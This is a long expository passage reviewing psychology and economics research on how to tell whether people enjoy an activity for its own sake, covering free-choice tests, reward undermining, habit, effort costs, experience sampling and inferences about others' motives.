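Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether animals will work for a payoff they can get free. In 1963, Glen Jensen reported that rats trained to press a lever for food often kept pressing it when a dish of the same food was in the cage. Allen Neuringer found similar behavior in pigeons in 1969. Other researchers have seen it in many species, though cats mostly eat the free food.

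The animals may keep pressing because they like the work or out of habit. In a 1997 review, Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus proposed another explanation, that an animal working for food learns about a source it may need later. The dish provides food but not this information, so the animal still has a reason to press, just as Alice still has a reason to donate. They also found that animals do less of this optional work when they are hungry or the work is harder, which suggests a mild preference that other needs easily outweigh.

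A lottery prize gives people some of the money they would otherwise have to work for. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) surveyed 117 winners and found that most had kept working, and that those whose work was central to their lives were less likely to quit. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) estimated that winners in Massachusetts earned about 11 cents less from work for each dollar of yearly prize money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) used Swedish records and found that winning reduced yearly earnings by roughly 1% of the prize.

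Even if most lottery winners keep working, it doesn't follow that most people enjoy their jobs. Few prizes replace a lifetime's wages, so most winners still have a financial reason to work. Even a prize that did replace them wouldn't provide the colleagues, standing or pension rights that come with a job. Inferring that winners who quit disliked their jobs is just as risky, because money also makes free time more valuable. A winner might like her job and still leave it to sail around the world because she likes sailing more.

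### Puzzles without pay

The usual laboratory test with people removes the payoff. The psychologist Edward Deci introduced it in 1971, and *Beyond Reinforcement*, by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, describes his procedure. Students came to three sessions to solve puzzles by assembling blocks into shapes shown in drawings. In the middle of each session, the experimenter told the student they could do more puzzles, read magazines or do anything else, then left the room for eight minutes. An observer secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles. Since nothing further seemed to depend on the puzzles, Deci took this time as a measure of how much the student liked them for their own sake.

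Deci tested how payment affects that liking. Half of the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then learned there was no money left to pay them for the third. These students spent considerably less of the break on puzzles in the third session than in the first. The drop was smaller among students who had never been paid.

This was weak evidence, since there were only 24 students. Ryan and colleagues describe the result as marginally significant and say a leading journal would very likely reject the paper today. Richard Ryan is Deci's longtime collaborator, so he had little reason to understate the result. They also point out that students may have felt they still had to perform, since the break fell in the middle of an experiment, in which case some of the time Deci counted as enjoyment was obedience.

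Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a similar study with nursery school children in 1973. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, they kept only about half of the children, those who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity. Some of these children drew for a promised "good player" award. In a free period days later, they spent less time drawing than children who had received no award. Children who received the award as a surprise showed no such decline.

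These results are a problem for an observer who relies on the free-choice test. Suppose a girl loves drawing, gets awards for it for a month and then draws less when the awards stop. An observer who first met her during that month would conclude that she had only ever drawn for the awards. But she drew happily before there were any, and the awards may have caused her to lose interest.

### The dispute over rewards

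Psychologists call this decline the undermining effect and have argued for decades about how common it is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about 100 studies and concluded that rewards don't generally reduce people's interest in an activity. In their 1996 reply to critics, *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, they wrote that the only negative effect occurs under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid.

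Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, summarize their own analysis of 128 experiments, which reached the opposite conclusion. They measured effects in standard deviations, so that −0.5 means that the average rewarded person fell half a standard deviation below the average unrewarded one. These are the main results once the rewards had stopped:

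| Reward | Effect on free-choice behavior | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Money, prizes and awards | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Rewards given as a surprise | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Rewards that did not depend on doing the task | −0.14 (could be chance) | 0.21 (could be chance) |

If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.34 means the average person who received money or a prize later spent less time on the task than about 63% of people who received no reward. The drop was larger among children than among college students, and children still showed it a week or more after the rewards ended.

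Deci and colleagues blame the disagreement on Cameron and Pierce's methods. They say Cameron and Pierce mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, included measurements taken while the rewards were still on offer, chose unsuitable comparison groups and discarded about 20% of the results as outliers. Deci and colleagues discarded about 4% of theirs. Mixing the tasks can't explain the whole disagreement, because every negative effect on free-choice behavior remained when Deci and colleagues added the boring tasks to their own analysis.

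Cameron and her coauthors then produced another analysis, which found that rewards for good performance either raised interest or made no difference, according to Bardach and Murayama in *The role of rewards in motivation*. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the new analysis appeared to repeat the earlier errors.

Pay for performance is the hardest case to judge. The largest drop in Deci and colleagues' analysis, −0.88, came from six studies in which some participants received less than the full reward. But these participants also learned from the smaller reward that they had done badly, while the comparison groups received no such feedback. In three studies where both groups received the same negative feedback, the reward made no significant difference, so discouragement may have contributed more to the drop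 than the money did.

Evidence from workplaces points the other way, but has a different weakness. Fang, Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a study of office workers at eight Taiwanese companies. Workers whose pay depended more on their own performance reported more interest in their work. However, the study did not assign workers to pay plans, and it found that people who care about rewards and feel in control of their lives tend to choose companies with such plans. The article appeared in a journal for pay professionals and says that they would have "a miserable profession" if incentives could not work.

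Some of the dispute arises because the two sides are asking different questions. Bardach and Murayama cite a 2017 study by Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky in which temporary rewards had a strongly positive net effect on engagement. The net effect can be positive even if people do somewhat less after the rewards end, because they did much more while the rewards lasted. Bardach and Murayama also suggest that a reward can get a reluctant learner started, after which the learning becomes enjoyable, much as Allport's student chose a course for its convenient hour and stayed for the subject. The same reward may hinder someone who is already absorbed.

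The most useful comparison for judging whether a person likes an activity is between interesting and dull tasks. In experiments that included both, rewards reduced later free-choice behavior by 0.68 standard deviations on the interesting tasks and had no clear effect on the dull ones (+0.18). One reason may be that hardly anybody does a dull task voluntarily, so there is little for a reward to undermine. A drop after payment ends is poor evidence that the person disliked the activity, because such drops are typical of activities people liked to begin with.

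The results also support giving people the payoff whether or not they do the task, instead of removing it. Rewards given this way had no significant effect on free-choice behavior, though only seven experiments tested this. Nearly all the studies in this literature used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to a job or a household.

### Doing less without liking less

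In the table of results, money and prizes reduced what people did by 0.34 standard deviations but reduced the interest they reported by only 0.07. People may do less after a reward ends for some reason other than lost interest. For example, Bardach and Murayama mention the idea that an unpaid task seems worse by contrast with the paid one that preceded it.

In the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, Ayabe tried to measure how much people liked an activity separately from how much they did it. Fifty-four people played a game in which they had to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. One group won money for success, another received praise and the third received nothing. Everyone then played again without rewards. The group that had won money now played less during breaks, when play was voluntary, but activity in their brains' reward regions during the game did not decline.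 In the group that never received anything, this brain activity fell, perhaps because they had tired of the game.

Brain activity is only an indirect sign of liking, and an earlier experiment with the same game found that this activity dropped after payment ended. Ayabe's result is still a reason to be cautious about the free-choice test, which counts anyone who stops playing as liking the game less.

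### Making the payoff worthless

A person who continues without a payoff may like the activity or may be acting from habit. To study habit in animals, experimenters make the payoff worthless and then see whether the animal still works for it. In an experiment published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets, so that they no longer wanted any. When he let the rats press the lever again, he delivered no pellets, so that they couldn't learn anything new during the test. Among the rats that had been made ill, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much.

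Adams and other researchers concluded that long training had turned a purposeful action into a habit. The test does not strictly rule out that the well-trained rats had come to enjoy pressing. The usual reason for preferring habit as the explanation is that repeating the same routine in the same cage should produce one.

Attempts to show the same thing in people have had mixed results. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to the loss of the payoff. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that well-practiced people fell back on outdated responses when they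 had to answer very quickly, but not when they had more time.

Hardwick's result suggests that people have habits but can usually override them when they stop to think. If so, the habitual bookkeeper is most likely to open her ledger when tired or distracted. An experimenter who makes a point of telling her that the accounts are no longer needed may never see the habit.

### Raising the cost

Researchers can also keep the payoff the same and make it harder to get. In a progressive-ratio test, an animal must do more for each reward than for the last, for example 2 lever presses, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. Researchers treat the break point, the last requirement the animal meets before giving up, as a measure of its motivation.

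The break point reflects both how much the animal wants the reward and how much it dislikes the work. Suppose a rat values a food pellet at 8 and each press at −0.2. It will press 32 times for a pellet, because the presses total −6.4, but not 64 times, because they would total −12.8. A second rat that values the pellet at 4 and each press at −0.1 will also press 32 times but not 64. A rat that enjoyed pressing would have no break point in this calculation, although a real one would eventually tire.

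Other designs come closer to measuring the dislike itself. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes mazes in which a rat can take a small reward from an open arm or climb a barrier to reach a larger one. In one version, researchers shrink the larger reward until the rat stops climbing. If the open arm holds two pellets and the rat switches to it when the other arm's reward has fallen to three, the effort of climbing must roughly cancel the value of the one extra pellet.

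Mao and colleagues wanted a way to tell whether someone does good for the right reason. Their example is a charity volunteer who may want to help or to impress a date. One could assign the date to work elsewhere, or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer still comes. They expected that a person who cares about helping would be less sensitive to these changes, and they tested the idea on artificial agents in a simple simulated world.

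The world contains a tall agent and a short agent that both live on fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and eat any fruit, but cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can eat only yellow fruit and can pick only from shrubs, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Mao and colleagues counted it as help whenever the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

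The researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit to make helping a greater sacrifice. The tall agent can't eat while crossing it, so a wider desert means more missed meals. They trained the agents with deserts up to 15 squares wide and tested them with widths up to 20, including some the agents hadn't seen in training.

They trained three tall agents that differed in how much they cared about the short agent. Each received the reward

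$$r' = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

where $r_{\text{tall}}$ is the reward for eating and the symbols with a tilde are running totals of each agent's recent rewards. (Here $\beta$ has nothing to do with present bias.) The second part is a penalty for being better off than the short agent. If the tall agent is ahead by 4, it loses 3 when $\beta$ is 0.75 but only 1 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

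The agent with a $\beta$ of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5 as the desert widened. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping as soon as there was any extra cost. The researchers had set the agents' motives themselves, so unlike in a study of human volunteers, they could check the test's ranking against the truth. The ranking was correct, but the trial was small, with one agent at each setting.

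An agent might also persist because it ignores costs of every kind. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues propose repeating the test with a morally neutral activity. An agent that crosses a wide desert to help, but not for an unimportant errand, is responding to the need for help. One that crosses for both may be inflexible. Mao and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and they say they can't yet draw conclusions about the agents' morality without it. They also doubt that these agents would notice and behave differently if the short agent were gone.

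Even with that control, persistence when an activity is very burdensome would show how strongly an agent is motivated, but not whether it values the activity. If the reluctant bookkeeper's accounts were worth 50 to her, she would work up to 25 hours on them even if she hated every hour. Similarly, the helpful agent gets no reward for the act of fetching fruit, which only takes up its time, and it would presumably have no reason to fetch any if the short agent could feed itself. A volunteer who stayed home once the charity had plenty of help might likewise be the one who cared most about the people it serves.

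### Combining the changes

No single change separates all the cases, but a few changes together separate nearly all of them. The first is to give the bookkeeper the finished accounts, without her having to do them, on an evening when she has nothing else to do. Otherwise, a bookkeeper who likes the work but likes the cinema more would stop working, just like one who wants only the finished accounts.

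If she does work, she may still be acting from habit. Repeating the offer in an unfamiliar place and at an unusual hour tests for this, because the desk and the end of supper are no longer there to trigger the habit. Someone who likes bookkeeping should still want to do it, as Allport's musician longed for his instrument when he was away from it.

A compulsion can persist across many situations. Bob the smoker, for example, would keep smoking in many imagined situations but doesn't necessarily value it. Steinhardt and Evans raise a similar doubt about a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked, since it is debatable whether a reflex reveals anything about his values. Whether people would give up the opportunity to do something may show more clearly what they want for themselves. A further step is therefore to offer the bookkeeper a way to lock up her ledgers so that she can't open them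 for a month.

| Why she works | Accounts free, evening empty | Accounts free, unfamiliar place and hour | Offer to lock the ledgers away |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | Works | Works | Refuses |
| She wants the accounts and dislikes the work | Stops | Stops | Has no reason to care once the accounts are free |
| Habit | Works, at least at first | Stops | May accept |
| Compulsion | Works | Works | May accept |

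These predictions assume that the experimenter provides every payoff, including praise and company, whether or not the person does the activity, and hasn't just ended a period of payment. They also assume that the bookkeeper hasn't come to find the effort itself rewarding. If she has, she belongs in the first row even if she began in the second.

Offering a lock is the least reliable of the three steps. In the Berkeley transcription experiment, hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents to be bound to a plan, so a refusal is weak evidence of enjoyment. Bob might refuse to have his cigarettes locked away because he expects to relapse anyway, and he would give the same three answers as a man who loves to smoke.

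## Reports and bodily signs of how an activity feels

Bob the smoker might describe a cigarette very differently from a man who loves smoking. An observer can ask for such descriptions and also look for bodily signs, such as a faint smile, that people control less easily than their words.

### Ratings of ordinary activities

The economist F. Thomas Juster used the term "process benefits" for the satisfaction people get from doing an activity, apart from anything it produces, which is nearly the same as activity value. In a US survey in the 1970s that also collected time-use diaries, people rated their enjoyment of various activities from 0 to 10, leaving aside how important the activities were. Juster reported in 1985 that people gave their own jobs about 8 on average, television about 6 and cleaning the house about 4.

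Those ratings concern activities in general, so a person rating her job may be thinking of her colleagues or her career rather than how she usually feels while working. Experience sampling avoids this by signaling people at random moments and asking what they are doing and how they feel. The day reconstruction method is less disruptive. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one.

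Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced day reconstruction in 2004 with a survey of 909 employed women in Texas. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) analyzed more than a million responses to a British phone app that used experience sampling.

| Activity | Texas: positive feelings, 0 to 6 | Britain: difference in happiness, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 4.59 | +6.4 |
| Exercise | 4.31 | +8.1 |
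| Watching television | 4.19 | +2.6 |
| Preparing food | 3.93 | +2.1 |
| Housework | 3.73 | −0.7 |
| Paid work | 3.62 | −5.4 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | −1.5 |

The British figures compare each person's ratings at different times, so exercise doesn't rank higher just because cheerful people do more of it. Paid work, which is near the top of Juster's ratings, is near the bottom of these, above only being ill in bed. Both results could be right, because a person can like having her job and dislike many of the hours she spends at it. The ratings of particular moments are better evidence of whether she would work those hours for their own sake.

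These scales have no natural zero, so although housework scores above the midpoint of the Texas scale, the women might not do it if nothing got cleaner. Relaxing, at 4.42, is the Texas survey's closest match to the bookkeepers' hour of nothing in particular. Housework scores 0.7 lower, which suggests that the average woman would rather relax. The ratings don't show how clean a house would have to be to make up the difference. The averages also hide exceptions. Time spent on administration and finances lowered the British users' happiness by about 2.5 points on average, but a few of them presumably enjoy bookkeeping.

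A person can feel good during an activity and still not want to be doing it. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre (1989) followed 78 workers for a week with experience sampling. People felt better when a task was challenging and they had the skill for it, which happened far more often at work than in leisure. But however good the experience was, they had less desire to be doing the activity when they were at work.

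### Is effort a cost?

Most models of choice subtract something for effort, as when the simulated warehouse worker lost 2 points for every step. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, tested whether mental effort feels bad. They combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, from flight simulation to surgery, and then rated the tasks on a standard questionnaire. People rated how hard they had to work on one item, and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt on another.

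On a 100-point scale, a task that people found 10 points more effortful was on average 8.5 points more frustrating. The link was weaker in studies from Asia but still clear. It was about equally strong whether or not people had graduated from university, and whether or not the task let them make their own decisions. Average frustration was only about 35, though, so the tasks were not especially unpleasant.

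Millions of people play chess, which is puzzling if effort feels bad. David and colleagues suggest that people enjoy chess despite the effort. In the terms used for the bookkeepers, an hour of chess might give a player +5 in excitement and mastery and −3 in effort, for an activity value of +2. The total is enough to tell whether she likes chess, but a helper who wants to make the game easier also needs to know whether the effort is the bad part, because if it isn't, he may spoil the game.

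The 8.5 makes the evidence on that point look stronger than it is. David and colleagues compared group averages, so they warn against concluding that an individual feels worse whenever she tries harder. The participants were also following researchers' instructions, usually for a fixed payment, and may have felt underpaid when a task was hard. In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) object that the effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. They add that it is unclear whether people had taken up any of the tasks on their own initiative.

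The wording of questions about effort seems to matter. In *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025), 902 people read difficult passages. The effort they felt the task demanded was associated with unpleasant feelings, while the effort they said they put in was associated with pleasant ones. What people compare the effort with also matters. In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (2023), Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht found little sign that people avoid mental effort when the alternative is doing nothing. If an hour of doing nothing counts as 0, mild effort may therefore not be negative.

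Asking about discomfort directly is safer than asking about effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, an experiment with a demanding memory task, changes in people's ratings of effort and discomfort correlated at only 0.46. As the task went on, effort ratings tended to fall while discomfort rose. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task.

### Two ways that effort can add value

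Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, accept that effort is costly but argue that people also value it. They write the expected value of making an effort as

$$EV = \sum_i P_i v_i + (r - c)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of each result, $v_i$ is its value, and $r$ and $c$ are the reward and the cost of the effort itself. Standard models leave out $r$. If $r$ is larger than $c$, the person enjoys the effort whatever comes of it.

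Effort can also make the result more valuable. People pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. In the simplest version of this idea, effort raises the value of a result from $v$ to $v + wev$, where $e$ is the amount of effort and $w$ is how much the person cares about having made it. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence for this effect than for people enjoying the effort itself.

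The difference matters when the test is to offer someone finished accounts. Suppose a bookkeeper values an hour of the work at −1 and ready-made accounts at 5. If $w$ is 0.1 and the hour takes 4 units of effort, accounts she makes herself are worth 5 + 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 7 to her. Doing them gives her 7 − 1 = 6 and accepting the offer gives her 5, so she turns it down, although she dislikes the work. An observer who saw only her refusal would think she enjoyed it. The observer could correct the mistake by asking her how the hour felt, or by waiting until nobody needed the accounts and seeing her stop.

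Bijleveld applies the same idea to generative AI in an article from Radboud University. He expects the technology to spare people a lot of annoying mental work but also to make the results less rewarding, because they take less effort.

### Learning to like effort

People may come to enjoy the feeling of effort itself if reward has regularly followed it, much as a hungry animal becomes attracted to a bell that regularly comes before food. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this learned industriousness. In a 1979 experiment that David and colleagues describe, Eisenberger's team rewarded five rats for running back and forth in an alley five times and another five for doing it once. The first group later worked harder at a new task, pressing a lever.

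That result could mean that the rats had learned to tolerate effort, not to like it. In experiments with people, there is also a risk that rewarding good performance may teach them to value success rather than effort. Researchers have recently avoided this problem by paying people according to the interval between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment the heart begins to pump out blood. This interval gets shorter when someone tries harder. In the first of these experiments, people who had earned more for shorter intervals later chose harder math problems than people who had received random rewards, even though they were no longer being paid. The effect was weaker when the comparison group had earned its rewards by performing well.

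In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) used the same method to test whether people also enjoy the effort. They had 194 people do 20 rounds of a memory task. One group earned 1 cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which the interval shortened, without knowing the rule. The other group received the same amounts in random order. Everyone then added up sets of four numbers without pay, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

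After hard problems, the group that had earned money for effort showed about 12 percentage points more smile-muscle activity than the other group, relative to the level before each problem. The groups did not differ in smile-muscle activity before or during the problems, in frowning, or in how much they said they wanted to do the problems or liked doing them.

So the smiles suggest pleasure that doesn't appear in the ratings. A smile that comes only after a hard problem might also express relief that it is over. Kraus and colleagues argue against this because, in the group paid for effort, people who smiled more also liked the hard problems more. But the same person did not reliably smile more after the problems she liked more. The experiment is better evidence that people can come to feel good about having made an effort than that they enjoy making it.

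Bodily signs of dislike are no easier to interpret. *Bumpy ride ahead* cites experiments in which the prospect of mental effort made people frown slightly or changed how well their skin conducted electricity, but notes that they didn't measure what people consciously felt. A chess player, for example, may frown throughout a game she very much wanted to play.

### Enjoyment and keeping at it

Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach (2017) asked people about their New Year's resolutions, most of which had a distant payoff such as better health or less debt. How much people enjoyed working toward the goal predicted whether they were still doing it two months later, but how much they valued the payoff didn't. The same was true of how long students studied in a library and how long people exercised at a gym, although both groups said they were there mainly for the later benefits.

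Payoffs may still strongly influence what people do. Nearly everyone who resolves to get fit cares about fitness, so they differ little in how much they value the payoff, and a factor that barely varies can't predict much. Enjoyment varies a lot more. Present bias should also strengthen the pattern, because the enjoyment comes now and the payoff later.

Enjoyment probably causes some of the persistence. In an earlier experiment by Woolley and Fishbach, people at a gym who chose the exercise they enjoyed most did about 50% more repetitions than people who chose the one they thought most effective.

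Milyavskaya, Galla and colleagues (2021), in *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, found a similar link when people could choose an easier option at any time. In one study, 63 students repeatedly chose between an easy and a hard number task, picking the hard one 37% of the time. This rate was about 14 percentage points higher for each extra point of liking for math on a 5-point scale. Students who liked math also reported less fatigue. In two further studies, with 447 and 884 high school students, those who liked math spent more of their time on it when they could switch to games or videos. The effect was small but consistent across all four studies.

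Seeing someone persist at an activity is some evidence that she enjoys it, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether she was free to stop. Suppose half of a group of bookkeepers like the work. If they can leave whenever they want without losing anything, perhaps 80% of those who like it will stay all evening, compared with 10% of the others. Seeing one of them stay then raises the probability that she likes it from 50% to 89%. If they would lose their wages by leaving, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and seeing her stay raises the probability only to 51%.

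Being free to stop also requires having something else to do. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* reports an experiment in which a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them nothing extra. Some found the task interesting, but others said they didn't want to sit and wait or wanted to stay in practice.

### Misery that people choose

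In a 1999 essay, *Because It Is There*, the economist George Loewenstein noted that mountaineers' own accounts are full of cold, exhaustion, illness, fear and days of boredom in a tent, yet the same people go back. He concluded that the pleasure of the activity can't explain this, and pointed instead to motives such as proving something to oneself or others, completing a goal, gaining mastery and finding meaning. Inzlicht and colleagues also cite climbers who value the sport because it is so hard, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

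A climber's week on a mountain would probably score worse in a day reconstruction survey than the reluctant bookkeeper's evenings. But the bookkeeper would gladly accept finished accounts, while most climbers would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. If a climber only wants to impress her friends, the climb is drudgery, and a secret helicopter ride would do. If she wants to meet the challenge herself, the unpleasant hours are part of something she values, and removing them would leave her without what she wanted.

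She may also remember the climb as more pleasant than it was. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly, though it still hurt. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, apparently because it had ended less painfully. Derrick Wirtz and colleagues (2003) found that students' memories of a spring break trip were better than the feelings they had reported during it at predicting whether they wanted to take a similar trip again.

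The climber's report afterwards is therefore the better predictor of whether she will go back, while her report on the mountain better predicts what the next climb will be like for her. Choosing which report should guide someone who wants to help her requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

People may also report what they think they ought to feel. Thomas Goetz and colleagues (2013) found that girls reported more anxiety than boys about math in general, but not when asked during math classes and tests. Stereotypes seem to affect general answers more than answers given in the moment. Similarly, a person who says she hates bookkeeping may be repeating its reputation.

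The opposite error can occur when people need to justify what they have done. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that it had been fun. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did, perhaps because $1 was too little to justify what they had said. If this is right, people may exaggerate their enjoyment most when the payoff is poor. But a large 2024 replication of a related experiment did not find the effect of free choice that this explanation predicts, so it is uncertain how common such exaggeration is.

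### When to trust a report over behavior

Reports deserve more weight than behavior when the person would lose a lot by stopping, or when she may be acting from habit or compulsion. If an employee needs her wages, her description of how she felt at work yesterday afternoon may reveal much more about whether she likes the job than her long hours do. A smoker's answer when asked whether he wants to quit is better evidence of whether he values smoking than another month of smoking.

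A person's behavior deserves more weight than her words when she is free to stop and has reason to shade her answer. An employee who tells her manager that she loves doing the accounts may be thinking of her next promotion. Doing a friend's accounts on a free Sunday, unpaid and with other things to do, is more convincing evidence. The amount of money at stake may not distort answers much. *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* (Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz, 2020) found no significant difference in reported enjoyment among 149 participants when some were paid five times as much as others per correct answer, though none of them stood to gain by claiming to enjoy the tasks.

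An observer should ask about a recent occasion rather than the activity in general. Bookkeeping's reputation is less likely to influence the answer to "How did last night's bookkeeping feel?" than the answer to "Do you like bookkeeping?" This is also a reason for caution about surveys that ask workers which tasks they would hand to AI. If someone says the bookkeeping felt awful but she would do it again, the observer should next ask whether she would be just as happy to find the accounts already done.

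## How people judge one another's motives

People usually judge whether a neighbor likes bookkeeping by watching what she does and guessing why. Few would test her by offering her finished accounts, or ask her to rate how last night's session felt. People rely on such guesses when they hire, manage and help one another, and psychologists have studied how people make them and where they go wrong.

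### Weighing reward against effort

One theory of how people make these guesses is the naïve utility calculus. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from a young age, people assume that others choose whatever brings them the most reward after subtracting the cost of getting it:

$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

Here $S$ is the result a person reaches, such as having a loaf of bread, and $R(S)$ is its value to her. $A$ is the action that produces it, and $C(A)$ is the cost of that action. The theory describes how ordinary observers assume people choose, which may differ from how people really choose.

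An observer can run this calculation backward. Suppose a man will walk 10 minutes for coffee but not 20, and will walk 20 minutes for bread but not 30. If every 10 minutes of walking subtracts 1 from the value of a trip, then the coffee is worth between 1 and 2 to him and the bread between 2 and 3. The observer can predict that he would choose the bread over the coffee if somebody brought both to his door, even though she has never seen him choose between them.

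People aren't that consistent, so the formal theory combines noisy choice with Bayes' rule, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Suppose the bread is worth either 1 or 5 to the man, the observer considers these equally likely, and a 30-minute walk has a value of −3 to him. Under the noisy-choice rule used for the student and her exam, he has an 88% chance of setting out if the bread is worth 5 and a 12% chance if it is worth 1. Seeing him set out once therefore raises the probability that the bread is worth 5 from 50% to 88%.

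Babies seem to make a simple version of this inference before they can walk, judging how much someone values a goal by the effort that person will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants cartoons in which a character jumped over a low barrier to reach one figure but turned back from a medium barrier. To reach another figure, the character jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. It reached the two figures equally often, and every jump took the same time.

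Then both figures stood equally close on level ground, and the character went to one of them. Infants usually look longer at events that surprise them. These infants looked for about 27 seconds on average when the character chose the figure it had made less effort to reach, and about 22 seconds when it chose the other. The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps or trenches, so the infants weren't just associating high jumps with liking.

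A conference paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports numerical tests of how people estimate the costs and rewards behind someone's route. In those tests, a model that infers costs and rewards together fit people's judgments better than simpler models that infer only a goal.

### When the effort is the attraction

In its simplest form, the theory places all the value in the goal and treats the action only as a cost. In the formula $V = a + \delta p$, the reward corresponds to the discounted payoff, $\delta p$, and the cost to a negative activity value, $a$. An observer who assumes that every action has a positive cost therefore assumes, before seeing any behavior, that everyone she watches is doing drudgery.

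The man who walks to get bread might enjoy the walk. If the bread is worth 1 to him and the 30-minute walk is also worth 1, his total is 2. That is the same total as for a man who values the bread at 5 and the walk at −3, so he sets out just as often. An observer using the plain theory would conclude that he loves the bread. If she had a loaf delivered to save him the trip and he stayed at home, his total would fall from 2 to 1.

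The theory can represent the keen walker if the observer allows costs to be negative. She has to give that possibility some probability from the start, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability that starts at zero. She still can't tell from one trip to the bakery which man she is watching. But if the bakery moves to 60 minutes away, the total falls to 5 − 6 = −1 for the bread lover and rises to 1 + 2 = 3 for the walker. The bread lover now sets out with a probability of 27%, and the walker with 95%.

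Liu and colleagues don't know how infants think about effort. Infants may imagine how strenuous a jump feels, or they may only estimate the force it takes. An observer who could only estimate force couldn't conceive of a character that enjoys jumping. The structured model that nearly solved the machine benchmark based on infant studies had the same limitation.

### What people think others work for

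Adults know that some people enjoy their work, but they seem to underestimate how many. In a 1995 survey of 486 prospective law students, 64% said they were pursuing law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought the same of their peers, while 62% thought their peers were pursuing law for the money. Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, calls this the extrinsic incentives bias. People think others care more than they themselves do about things like pay and job security, and less about things like learning.

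Heath tested this in four studies. In the first, 74 business students at the University of Chicago ranked eight motives for themselves. They then predicted how their classmates, and managers and customer service representatives at Citibank, would rank the same motives. Only 22% of the students put pay, benefits, security or praise first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the representatives would. The students' predictions for the representatives were nearly the reverse of how 29 representatives ranked the motives themselves.

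| Motive | Representatives' own ranking | Students' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Developing skills | 1 | 6 |
| Accomplishing something worthwhile | 2 | 7 |
| Learning new things | 3 | 8 |
| Benefits | 4 | 3 |
| Job security | 5 | 2 |
| Feeling good about oneself | 6 | 5 |
| Pay | 7 | 1 |
| Praise from a manager | 8 | 4 |

Heath offered students $10 each if their predictions were reasonably accurate. About half expected to win, but only 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else wanted exactly what they wanted, 62% would have won.

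Vanity could explain some of this bias, since people may like to think their own motives are nobler than other people's. In the second study, Heath had 47 other students rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained after he accounted for these ratings.

The third study suggests that an observer's own dislike of a job is another cause of the bias. Students read descriptions of jobs two classmates had held and predicted how those classmates would respond to different ways of presenting a bonus or an assignment. Students who disliked a job showed a clear bias about the person who had held it, while those who liked it showed almost none. An observer who hates bookkeeping may therefore be especially quick to decide that a bookkeeper works mainly for the money.

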